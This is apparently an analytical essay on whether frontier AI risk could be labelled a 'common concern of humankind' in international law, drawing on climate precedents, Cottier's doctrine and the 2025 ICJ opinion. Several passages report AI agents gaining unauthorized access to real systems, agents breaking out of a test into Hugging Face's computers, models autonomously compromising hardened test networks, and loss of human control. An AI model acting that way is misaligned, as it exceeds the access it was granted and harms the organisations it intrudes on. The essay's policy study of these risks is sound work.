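# Frontier AI risk as a common concern of humankind: what the legal label would require and permit

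## What "common concern of humankind" means in law

"Common concern of humankind" is a label in international law for a problem that states accept as the legitimate business of all of them. It does not make anything common property. States have applied it to climate change and the conservation of biological diversity. The phrase alone does little to establish what a state could demand of other states, or would owe them, if the risks of the most advanced AI carried the same label. The answer depends on what states have meant by the phrase, which of the documents that contain it are binding and on whom, and how much of what scholars derive from it is already law.

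On 23 September 2026, the heads of major AI companies appealed to the United Nations to regulate the technology they develop. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). About two weeks earlier, the UN's human rights chief had given a similar warning (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, 2026). But neither a company nor a UN official can make AI risk a common concern of humankind in law. That requires recognition, which means that states themselves accept a problem as a common concern in a treaty, a resolution or their consistent practice.

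Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe cross-border harm from frontier AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A biased hiring tool falls outside this definition. Governments used "frontier" in much the same sense at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. They said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, in a passage quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The models that count as frontier change as AI improves, which is awkward for lawyers because a legal text has to settle which models it covers. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 leaves part of that work to federal agencies. They are to design a voluntary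 scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to "covered frontier models" before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Common concern" entered climate law as a substitute for a more ambitious phrase, "common heritage". In 1988 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to take up an item called "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". By 18 November Malta's own revised draft had a different title, and on 6 December the General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote as resolution 43/53, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). The word "heritage" appears in the resolution only where it thanks Malta for proposing the item. The first operative paragraph recognises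 that "climate change is a common concern of mankind", since climate sustains life on earth.

Common concern applies to a problem and leaves ownership and sovereignty in place, so an AI model would still belong to the company that trained it and a data centre would still be under the law of the state where it stands. Common heritage, which states apply to the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction, instead takes a resource out of individual ownership and puts it under shared control, as Cottier, Aerni and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change*.

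The Assembly mostly used its new label to start work on climate change. Resolution 43/53 endorsed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body that the UN's weather and environment agencies were then setting up, and urged governments to treat climate change as a priority. It also asked the heads of those agencies for a review covering existing legal instruments and possible elements of a future climate convention. It did not oblige any state to cut emissions. States adopted the convention four years later, and its preamble recalls the resolution. It is harder to say whether the label brought the treaty about. Thomas Cottier, the Swiss scholar of international economic law who has done most to develop the idea, says only, in passing, that the convention's statement of common concern "supported, and perhaps triggered" a first commitment to cooperate (*The Principle of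 Common Concern of Humankind*, 2021).

In treaties, the phrase has appeared in preambles, which give the reasons for a treaty and help lawyers interpret its articles. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) applies the label to both the changing climate and the resulting harm. The same preamble reaffirms state sovereignty, along with each state's right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility not to damage the environment of others. The Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) affirms that conserving biological diversity is a common concern, and in the next line reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The eleventh preambular paragraph of the Paris Agreement (2015) repeats the label for climate change and adds that parties "should" respect, promote and consider their human rights obligations when they act on climate.

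A government can accept the label and keep legal authority over its own AI companies and territory, since states kept equivalent authority when they accepted the label in 1992. The 1992 drafting applies the label to a problem or a task (a changing climate, the work of conservation) rather than to the atmosphere or the species themselves. A careful drafter would therefore attach it to frontier AI risk, not to AI as such.

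On the plain meaning of the words, recognising a common concern of humankind commits a state to very little. Cottier and colleagues read "common" to mean that an issue reaches beyond a single state, and "concern" to mean an unresolved problem that states ought to address. On this reading, a state that recognises a common concern agrees that the shared problem exists, but recognition does not yet "entail per se an obligation to act upon the problem". Treaties have also applied the label to matters of very different weight. A 1949 treaty described tuna as of common concern to its parties, a 2001 treaty used the phrase for plant genetic resources, and a 2003 convention used it for safeguarding intangible cultural heritage, where Cottier finds that it has no normative dimension.

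Governments have nonetheless disagreed over the phrase. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law, spent years drafting guidelines on protecting the atmosphere. Its rapporteur, Shinya Murase, wanted to call atmospheric degradation a common concern of humankind. Other members objected, and the drafters settled on "pressing concern of the international community as a whole". *Sovereignty Strikes Back* (Ahmad and Bogdanova, 2025) recounts that most of the states that commented at the time, including China, supported the change. Opinion shifted after the Paris Agreement. Finland and Japan, which had backed the weaker wording, asked for the original, and the Commission restored it to the preamble in 2021. Finland, speaking for the Nordic countries, linked the earlier omission to "a lack of clarity as to the precise legal implications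 of the concept". Those implications are still unclear, which is the main difficulty for lawyers.

### How international law binds a state

The effect of recognition depends first on its form. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a treaty on frontier AI risk would not bind the United States or China unless they became parties. Customary international law binds states without their signature. It consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, although a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can exempt itself. Custom already includes a duty to prevent transboundary harm, under which a state must not let activities under its control cause significant harm to other states. The standard is due diligence, meaning that a state must do what can reasonably be expected of it but does not have to guarantee the result.

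A General Assembly resolution like 43/53 is a recommendation, but it can count as evidence of custom because it may show what states accept as law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, treated states' adoption of a 1970 Assembly declaration on friendly relations as such evidence. It relied on that reasoning again in its climate change opinion, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), when it held that states have a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment. It cited the 1970 declaration together with later environmental declarations, treaties and related state practice. One resolution on frontier AI risk would be a piece of evidence, but it would need years of state conduct behind it before a court could call the result custom.

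An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. Unlike a judgment in a dispute between states, which binds the parties, it binds nobody, and the body that asked may choose whether to act on it, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains in *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025).

The 2025 climate opinion began with a campaign by young people in the Pacific, which the island state of Vanuatu took to the General Assembly. In March 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 77/276, co-sponsored by 132 states, without a vote. It asked the Court what states must do under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow if they breach those obligations and cause significant harm. The Court received 91 written statements, more than in any earlier advisory case,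 and in December 2024 it heard 96 states and 11 international organisations over two weeks, by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count.

The Court delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. Eleven judges attached opinions or declarations, alone or jointly.

The Court's 2025 climate opinion is non-binding. One participant had complained that by answering, the Court would be making law, and the judges replied, quoting an earlier case, that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate". If that is right, a state that ignores the opinion disobeys no order, but the treaties and customary rules that the Court described still bind it as they did before. Leaving a treaty does not end the customary duties, a point that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin connects to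 the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. A government that disagrees has to argue that a unanimous court misread the law, which is an uncomfortable position in any later case. The opinion carries less weight for AI because the Assembly's question and the Court's answer were about greenhouse gases, so anyone who relies on it for frontier AI risk is arguing by analogy.

### Cottier's doctrine

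Cottier has made the fullest attempt to turn the label into a legal principle with consequences. From 2015 he led a research project in Switzerland in which he and a group of doctoral students applied the idea to problems from marine plastic to monetary stability. The project produced a book in 2021. Cottier would reserve the label for problems likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare. He names cyberspace, information technology and big data among the areas the project left "untapped". On this view, three things follow once states recognise a common concern. Ahmad and Bogdanova, who both wrote their doctorates under Cottier, set them out most clearly.

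The first is cooperation. International law already requires states to cooperate, but only in particular fields, and these duties mostly oblige them to follow a process. Cottier wants a stronger duty, under which states would have to consult openly and in good faith to set up institutions that can solve the problem, agree on who does what, and then carry it out on time.

Cottier uses the term "homework" for the action a state owes at home. Each state would have to take adequate steps within its own jurisdiction, as far as its resources allow and with regard to fairness. This covers both its treaty obligations and measures it adopts on its own initiative. Some of those measures would indirectly affect conduct abroad, as when a state makes access to its market depend on how a foreign producer behaves.

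The boldest consequence is unilateral action. Cottier argues that when other states free-ride or refuse to comply, a state should have a responsibility to respond, including by countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that answer another state's breach. He would require the measure to be necessary and proportionate, the state to give notice and act transparently, and courts to be able to review what it did. A state might, for instance, restrict exports of advanced chips to a country that let its developers release dangerous models without testing them. Cottier's own example is the European Union's extension of its emissions trading scheme to flights in and out of its territory. Other governments objected strongly and the EU pulled back, but Cottier and colleagues credit the measure with bringing those governments to negotiate in the UN's civil aviation agency.

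The doctrine is a scholar's proposal, as its supporters openly acknowledge. Ahmad and Bogdanova call it a "propositional framework". They report that scholars broadly agree that recognition brings a duty to cooperate, but that no international legal instrument has yet formally endorsed the link. They describe its rule for unilateral measures against human rights abuses as *de lege ferenda*, meaning law as it ought to be. Cottier also insists that the doctrine does not compel any state to subscribe to it. That is a large concession for AI, because the consent that would matter most is that of the AI-leading states, where developers build frontier AI or where most of the computing power for it is located. These are chiefly the United States and China. A lawyer who cited the doctrine against either of them as existing law would quickly lose the argument, though she could use it to identify what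 her government might try to negotiate.

### Testing what the label adds

She can apply the same test to any duty derived from the label by asking whether her state already owes it under a treaty or custom, and whether the label would widen it, strengthen it or merely restate it. Widening a duty means extending it to harms or states it does not yet cover. Strengthening it means requiring more care or letting more states complain of a breach. A label that only restates a duty may still help politically, but it gives her no new legal claim. Permissions need the same scrutiny, since a state may already be free to do what the label supposedly allows.

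*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, to act with due diligence and to cooperate against the threat. It bases this on the precautionary principle, under which states must act against potentially severe risks to human health before the evidence is conclusive, and suggests that the claim could be tested before human rights bodies and tribunals. If that is right, recognising AI risk as a common concern would mostly restate what states already owe. The International Court of Justice gave precaution a more modest role in its 2025 climate opinion, as a principle that guides how states interpret and apply other rules. On that reading, a lawyer could not rely on precaution alone and would have to show that the duty to prevent harm or the duty to cooperate, which the Court framed for the environment, extends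 to harm done by software.

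## Testing whether frontier AI risk qualifies

Any argument about new duties depends first on whether frontier AI risk is the kind of problem the label suits and whether states have accepted it as one. The answers can differ. States have called the safeguarding of intangible heritage a common concern, although the loss of a traditional craft does not cause wars. A problem could also pass every test that scholars have devised without any government having recognised it as a common concern.

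### Cottier's criteria

Earlier scholars said that a common concern should be truly fundamental or should reflect universal values. Ahmad and Bogdanova object that these descriptions provide no way to exclude a problem. Cottier's test first requires a real cross-border threat that two or more states must act together to resolve or prevent. A polluted river on a shared border would meet that requirement, so he adds a threshold that the problem must be likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare, which he regards as the core functions of international law.

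Frontier AI risk crosses borders most clearly when the harm travels over computer networks. A developer in California can sell access to a model almost anywhere, and an agent built on that model can reach a target in a country with no AI industry of its own. In November 2026, the government of Barbados and the UN hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. When asked there, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

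Tests can partly measure how far a model could get inside a network like that bank's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on simulated company networks. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The first model to compromise even the institute's small, weakly defended test network was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April that year.

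The test conditions favoured the attacker because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A bank with a competent security team should be harder to attack, and a criminal would first have to get past the developer's safeguards. Even so, $168 is too little to deter many attackers, and they could attack from a distance.

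Cottier asks for a *real* problem, and for cyber harm there is at least one incident to cite. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test run by OpenAI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI afterwards described current safeguards as "unravelling". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants much stricter control of AI, but several governments drew a similar lesson. Their leaders noted in a joint call that September that AI systems had been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The evidence is thinner for biological weapons, which UNRIC's *Committing to the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the international sphere* lists as a possible misuse, so a lawyer would have to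 argue that part of the case from what could happen.

The definition of frontier AI risk requires severe harm across borders, so it already leaves domestic harm to national law. Critics of the label can fairly point out that a lot of AI harm is domestic. A hospital that relies on a faulty triage tool, for example, injures its own patients, and the government of that country can deal with the hospital. Accidents with frontier models can be local too, as when an agent deletes its owner's files. Climate law has the same division between local and global harm. Soot from a coal plant mostly affects people nearby, but climate change is still a global matter because the plant's carbon dioxide affects everyone.

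### Whether the problem needs everyone

Frontier AI risk less obviously calls for collective action by all of humankind. In an interview published by Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", meaning the United States and China. If so, those two governments could in principle deal with most of the danger at its source by agreeing with each other, and other states would have little to add. Greenhouse gases are different because almost every economy emits them.

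This hardly matters on Cottier's wording, which requires only that two or more states act together. The United States and China also face a textbook collective action problem, because each can fear that if it holds its own companies back, the other's will pull ahead. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had this in mind when he warned in a September speech that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

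A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave gaps that other states would have to fill. A third country could host developers who wanted to escape the deal. Attackers can work from anywhere, and much of the defence has to happen where the victims are. Some of the testing also has to be done outside the leading AI states. In November the UN's scientific panel urged countries to test AI systems in their own languages to find where they "fall short or are unsafe", allAfrica reports. Frontier AI risk therefore meets the criterion, but the argument for involving all states rests on the spread of the technology and on defence against it, whereas for climate change it could also rest on the source of the problem.

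### Peace, stability and welfare

The best evidence on whether frontier AI risk meets Cottier's threshold comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its Preliminary Report, published in July, is an "evidence-based assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve independently of any government, company or institution. For a lawyer, the panel is AI's closest equivalent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

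In the passages that the United Nations chose to quote, the panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", whether malicious people direct it or it acts by itself, and that neither scientists nor governments are keeping up with it. Its central finding was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also identified a problem with waiting for clear evidence, which may arrive too late to be used, according to beSpacific's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*.

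This claim does not quite meet Cottier's threshold, which is that damage must be likely. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, put it more precisely when he told Global Issues that, as capabilities increase, science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A government that opposed the label would argue that being unable to rule out harm does not make it likely.

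The best answer is historical. When the General Assembly called climate change a common concern in December 1988, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had not yet published a single report. The Assembly's own wording was that human activities "could change global climate patterns". States recognised the problem on the strength of a serious possibility, and used the recognition to get the science done. If they had applied Cottier's threshold strictly, climate change itself might have had to wait. (The precautionary principle, which also concerns action under uncertainty, belongs with the duties states already have.)

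Some researchers think AI could plausibly kill everyone, while others regard the idea as a distraction. Opponents of the label can quote one group against the other for as long as the debate lasts, and the panel's task, as a commentary from Fudan University explains, is to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. A lawyer arguing for the label need not take a side, because Cottier's threshold does not mention extinction. A cyberattack that stopped hospitals and payment systems in several countries for a week would damage stability and welfare, and it could endanger peace if one government blamed another for it. People who dismiss the possibility of extinction can still accept that such an attack is a risk worth every state's attention.

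States have also started to treat AI as a matter of peace and security. AI company heads made their appeal to the UN on 23 September 2026 before the Security Council, where Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. This is helpful but modest evidence, because holding a meeting falls well short of formally determining that something is a threat to the peace. The Council can make that determination under the UN Charter, and doing so opens the way to sanctions.

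### Murase's analogy

Murase, the rapporteur who wanted the label for atmospheric degradation, instead reasoned by analogy from problems that states had already recognised as common concerns. He defended this as progressive development of the law, which he considered suitable where state practice has not yet produced enough law, so long as the result conforms to emerging principles and customary rules. According to Ahmad and Bogdanova, the analogy depends on whether the new problem is as grave and urgent as the recognised ones, and whether action across borders is as indispensable.

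Frontier AI risk has a stronger claim to urgency than climate change, which builds up over decades. About eight months passed between the first model's success against the UK institute's easy network and the report that two models had beaten the hardest one. It is uncertain which risk is graver, because climate damage is already visible and measurable, while most of the feared damage from AI has not occurred. There is also no unit for the danger from an AI model comparable to parts per million for the concentration of carbon dioxide.

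Frontier AI also causes harm differently from climate change. Carbon dioxide mixes into the same atmosphere wherever it is emitted, so every emitter contributes to the harm and every state suffers some of it. A frontier model harms people abroad only if someone misuses it or something goes wrong, and the harm then falls on particular victims. Biological diversity may be the closer precedent. A forest, like a data centre, can lie entirely within one state, which keeps its sovereign rights over it. Governments nevertheless agreed in 1992 that conserving biological diversity was a common concern. A lawyer arguing that AI risk qualifies could rely on that precedent without claiming that a model resembles the atmosphere.

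Murase's experience should temper expectations. He was extending the label only from the climate to the atmosphere, which overlap heavily, and his colleagues still refused to accept it until 2021. Extending it to software would be a much larger step. Cottier's criteria and Murase's method both support the conclusion that frontier AI risk could properly carry the label, but neither would persuade a government that preferred to reject it.

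### How wide to draw the label

The more problems the common concern label covers, the less a state concedes by accepting it. Cottier's project tested the label on inequality and migration, and a sceptic might say that it already excludes very little. The temptation to stretch it is strong for AI, because the technology affects almost everything governments do.

Applying the label to all AI would have the broadest appeal. It would match how the UN discusses AI. The United Nations reported that at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres asked for a child safety pledge, for human decisions in justice and policing, and for every data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030. The label would also appeal to poorer states, many of which worry more about being left without AI than about its dangers. But most of what it covered would fail Cottier's criteria.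 It would also make the use of AI in a country's schools and courts a legitimate concern of every other country, which few governments would accept, and China would be the least likely to. A label this wide might win a large majority in the General Assembly but give lawyers almost nothing they could apply.

At the other extreme, the label could cover only the loss of human control over AI. Politically this may be the easiest version to agree on, since no government stands to gain from a system that nobody controls, and leaders who agree on little else already repeat the phrase "human control". But experts disagree most about this danger, and the best measurements concern something else. A criminal who pays $168 to break into a bank with an AI model is still in control of the model, so the UK institute's results would lie outside the label or at its edge. When agents break out of a test and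 into another company's computers, lawyers will also disagree about whether the cause was loss of control or a badly built test.

Severe risks from frontier AI are the most defensible scope for the label. They include misuse, for which the evidence is strongest, as well as accidents and loss of control. The hospital's triage tool would remain the responsibility of the hospital's own government. But the frontier moves, and a capability that only the best models have in December 2026 may be in cheap models a year or two later. Read literally, the label would then stop covering a danger that had become more widespread. A drafter can avoid this by basing the definition on what a model can do, so that a model stays covered for as long as it can cause severe harm, even after better models appear.

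This scope offers less to states that mainly want access to AI, and they hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. Ahmad and Bogdanova offer a partial remedy by arguing that, within a recognised field, a narrower issue qualifies for the label to the extent that it is connected to the main problem. Technology transfer to developing countries, for example, qualifies only where a shortage of low-carbon technology holds back climate action. Under a frontier AI label, the ability of poorer states to test models could qualify if dangerous faults would otherwise go unnoticed there, but cheap tutoring software could not.

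### Whether states have recognised it

No known treaty, resolution or government statement calls AI, or any risk from AI, a common concern of humankind, though one may exist. The Geneva dialogue alone had participants from nearly 170 states, and one delegation could have used the phrase without anyone remarking on it. An isolated use would not amount to recognition.

Many governments have used language similar to "common concern of humankind", but states and their lawyers choose between such phrases with care. In the International Law Commission's dispute over the atmosphere, the drafters chose a substitute precisely because it avoided that phrase. A court would therefore hesitate to treat a near-synonym as equivalent, so each text on AI needs to be read for the wording its signatories accepted.

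The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 contains the closest wording to "common concern of humankind" that both leading AI states, the United States and China, have endorsed. The 28 signatory countries agreed to focus on identifying "AI safety risks of shared concern", as Computer Weekly reported. The phrase applies to risks rather than to AI itself, as a careful drafter would want. But the concern is shared by the signatories rather than by humankind, and they agreed only to identify the risks, without committing themselves on which ones qualify. Although the declaration is a political statement and binds no one, it is still the best single document for a lawyer looking for joint recognition by the United States and China.

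A few weeks earlier, China had set out its own position in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which describes the governance of AI as "a common task faced by all countries in the world" that bears on the future of humanity. This is close in spirit to the common concern formula, and it is phrased on behalf of every country, whereas Bletchley spoke for 28. But the common task is governing AI in general, and severe risk is only one part of it. China also issued the text alone, as a list of suggestions. International courts have occasionally held a state to a public declaration by its leaders, but only where the declaration was specific and showed an intention to be bound. The Initiative's wording, "would like to suggest", shows no such intention.

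The Chinese text also suggests the terms on which China might accept the label. The ministry insists on respect for national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI, and it opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. This position is hard to reconcile with the third consequence Cottier draws from the label, under which a state could restrict trade with another that refused to cooperate. China could recognise frontier AI risk as a common concern while rejecting that consequence.

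States in the General Assembly have treated AI mainly as a development issue. The United States drafted resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution addresses the use of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and does not cover military AI. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, states committed to strengthening the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity and called for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly set up both by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

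All three texts are recommendations. They matter legally because states agreed to them without a recorded split, accepting AI governance as a proper subject for the whole UN membership. That satisfies one part of the meaning of common concern, which is that the subject is the legitimate business of all states. But none of the texts states that a particular danger from AI is everyone's problem. The AI resolutions mostly put the opportunity first, unlike the Assembly's 1988 resolution, which began with the danger.

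The Geneva dialogue did little to change this. It was a forum for discussion and could not bind anyone. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three academics on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reviewed the participants' statements for common ground. Participants were divided on human rights. Many wanted some coordination of regulation, but their statements offered very little on a forum that could keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Universal access to AI technology was the recurring theme. Anyone hoping to show a settled practice of treating frontier AI risk as a common concern would have to explain why participants in the most inclusive meeting yet held on AI agreed mainly on access.

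Political concern about AI has since grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued the same week, was signed by leaders or ministers from 20 states and by the president of the European Commission. The signatories wrote that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed" and that AI must remain under human control. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa are among the 20 states, so the concern is no longer purely Western. The United States and China did not sign. The text is an appeal and creates no obligations, even for its signatories.

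A declaration that followed in Paris on 9 November goes furthest in substance. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They name cyber and biological misuse and loss of control among the dangers. Together, these statements contain nearly everything in Cottier's test except the label "common concern". But only six governments signed on the first day, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies, which cannot make international law. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government had signed.

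At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year, and that the summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. His call for discussions is evidence that states have not yet agreed. But a framework of this kind would need a preamble, in which states could recognize frontier AI risk as a common concern.

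IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings between researchers from China and Western countries, asks states to adopt a related label. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone and from which nobody can be excluded. The label refers to the remedy, safety, rather than the risk that a common concern would identify, and it has no settled legal consequences. The statement's reasoning, that the risks are global and so need global governance, equally supports recognising a common concern. But that recognition has to come from governments, and the statement came from scientists.

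The most recent statements from the leading AI states are brief and mostly spoken. In September, according to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Two months later, after talks with President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement is specific enough to bind anyone. But they suggest that both governments see a shared danger, and that the United States objects more to international institutions than to the idea that the danger exists. A common-concern label in a preamble creates no institutions, which may be the best argument for it in Washington.

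On this record, states have not recognised frontier AI risk as a common concern of humankind. They have stated most of the elements of that recognition, but in separate documents with different signatories each time. The climate precedent suggests that a small state could bring these elements together: Malta raised climate change at the UN General Assembly in 1988, and the Assembly recognised it as a common concern of mankind that year. Barbados, which has just hosted a summit on frontier AI risk, could make a similar proposal.

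### A specimen clause

A drafter who wanted a treaty to recognize frontier AI risk as a common concern of humankind could closely follow the opening words of the climate convention. Each column contains a full clause, which reads from top to bottom.

| Part of the clause | Climate convention (1992) | Specimen for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Acknowledging that" | Acknowledging that |
| Problem | "change in the Earth's climate" | the risk of severe cross-border harm from the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models and the agents built on them, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, |
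| Harm | "and its adverse effects" | and the effects of such harm when it occurs, |
| Label | "are a common concern of humankind" | are a common concern of humankind |

The specimen clause is longer than the 1992 text because it has to exclude more. The 1992 text did not have to specify which climate it meant, but a clause on "artificial intelligence" alone would cover every chatbot. The word "severe" expresses most of Cottier's threshold. The 1992 convention defines the "adverse effects" of climate change in its first article, and a treaty on AI would likewise need to define "severe" in its body. It would also need to define the models covered, because "frontier" is a moving boundary. The line about effects would let a state that had suffered an attack invoke the clause when it asked others for help. Without that line, an opponent could argue that the common concern ended once the risk had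 turned into damage.

The specimen neither includes nor excludes military AI, and "misuse" could be read to cover a government's own cyberattack. The leading AI states would probably ask for a military exclusion like the one in resolution 78/265. Such an exclusion would remove some of the most serious cross-border harms from the label. These states would also want a line reaffirming state sovereignty, like the one in the climate convention, and China might well ask for another opposing unilateral coercive measures.

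## What the label adds to duties states already have

Before 2025, most states' legal advisers would probably have said that adopting a clause like the specimen imposed no new duties. On this older view, the phrase "common concern of humankind" justifies international attention to a problem, but any duty to act comes from a treaty's articles or from custom.

The International Law Commission took roughly this view when it dropped the label from its atmosphere guidelines in 2015. Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, records that the Commission preferred to state the gravity of the problem as a fact, "not as a normative statement", and that some members wanted to know how the label related to obligations *erga omnes*. A state owes these obligations to the international community as a whole, so every other state has a legal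 interest in whether it complies.

Scholars had given the phrase more meaning than that, though they disagreed about how much. According to Sánchez Castillo's survey, Dinah Shelton argues that a common concern no longer falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of individual states, and Duncan French argues that it justifies collective action. Edith Brown Weiss also sees it as a basis for national action. Most of these interpretations let a state raise a problem or act on it without first explaining why the problem is its business, but they do not require the state to do anything.

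The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion persuaded some lawyers that the phrase now carries more legal weight. In *The Common Concern of Humanity*, Omar Grech, who teaches international law at the University of Malta, recalls Judge Manfred Lachs saying at a meeting in Malta in 1990 that the concept had not yet "crossed the threshold into the kingdom of law". Grech thinks the 2025 opinion has brought it much closer. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had mentioned the label in its own climate opinion of 2024, but only as context. The European Court of Human Rights had used it that year to widen the range of people who could sue over climate change. Grech argues that the International Court of Justice went further by making the label part of its reasoning about treaties, cooperation and obligations *erga omnes*, but concedes that the Court did not declare it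 a binding rule of custom.

In *The ICJ Gives ‘Common Concern’ Principle Legal Teeth*, Ye-Eun Uhm (2025) goes further, counting 11 uses of the phrase and writing that the Court affirmed it as "a legal principle with concrete implications", above all for the duty to cooperate. Jahn and Suchantke also connect the Court's use of the label with its treatment of cooperation as a duty that courts can enforce.

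### What the Court did with the phrase

The text of the opinion, as the United Nations published it, supports Grech better than Uhm. Uhm relies most on a short paragraph that closes the Court's discussion of cooperation. "Climate change is a common concern", the judges wrote, and in the next sentence they called cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". The Court had established the duty to cooperate as custom much earlier, without using the label, so the second sentence does not depend on the first, though it seems to when the two are read alone. The Court traced the duty to prevent harm to its own case law, going back to a 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters. Both duties would stand even if the opinion never mentioned common concern.

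The Court also listed the law most directly relevant to climate change: treaties, the two customary duties, human rights law and five guiding principles, including equity and precaution. Common concern is not on the list. This does not prove that the label has no force, because the judges said that other rules might be relevant. But they also said that, within the climate treaties, the guiding principles are not standalone obligations, so a phrase left out of even that group seems unlikely to create duties by itself.

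At times the Court seems to have used "common concern" in its everyday sense. It said the ozone treaties regulate "an issue of common concern", but Sánchez Castillo found only five treaties that contain the label, and none of them is an ozone treaty.

The label does contribute to the reasoning in a few places. The judges said that states need to share technical knowledge about climate change because the problem is scientifically complex and an issue of common concern. When they paraphrased the Paris Agreement's preamble, they wrote that *because* climate change is a common concern, parties should consider their obligations on matters such as fairness between generations. The preamble itself uses the words "acknowledging that", so the judges turned an acknowledgement into a reason, although "should" still expresses encouragement.

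The label mattered most when the Court decided who may complain of a breach. The Court recalled that the climate convention and the Paris Agreement both call climate change a common concern, and concluded that these treaties protect an essential interest of all states. Each party therefore owes its obligations to every other party. Grech is right to treat this as a legal consequence of the label. For the customary duties, though, the Court relied instead on the interest all states share in global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas.

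The Court took the duties from treaties and custom, and used the label to help decide what those duties require and to whom states owe them. For climate change, the label could reinforce three treaties, but frontier AI risk has no comparable treaty. A General Assembly resolution recognising the risk would have little to reinforce except the customary duties, and it is uncertain how far those apply to software.

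### What recognition could do for AI

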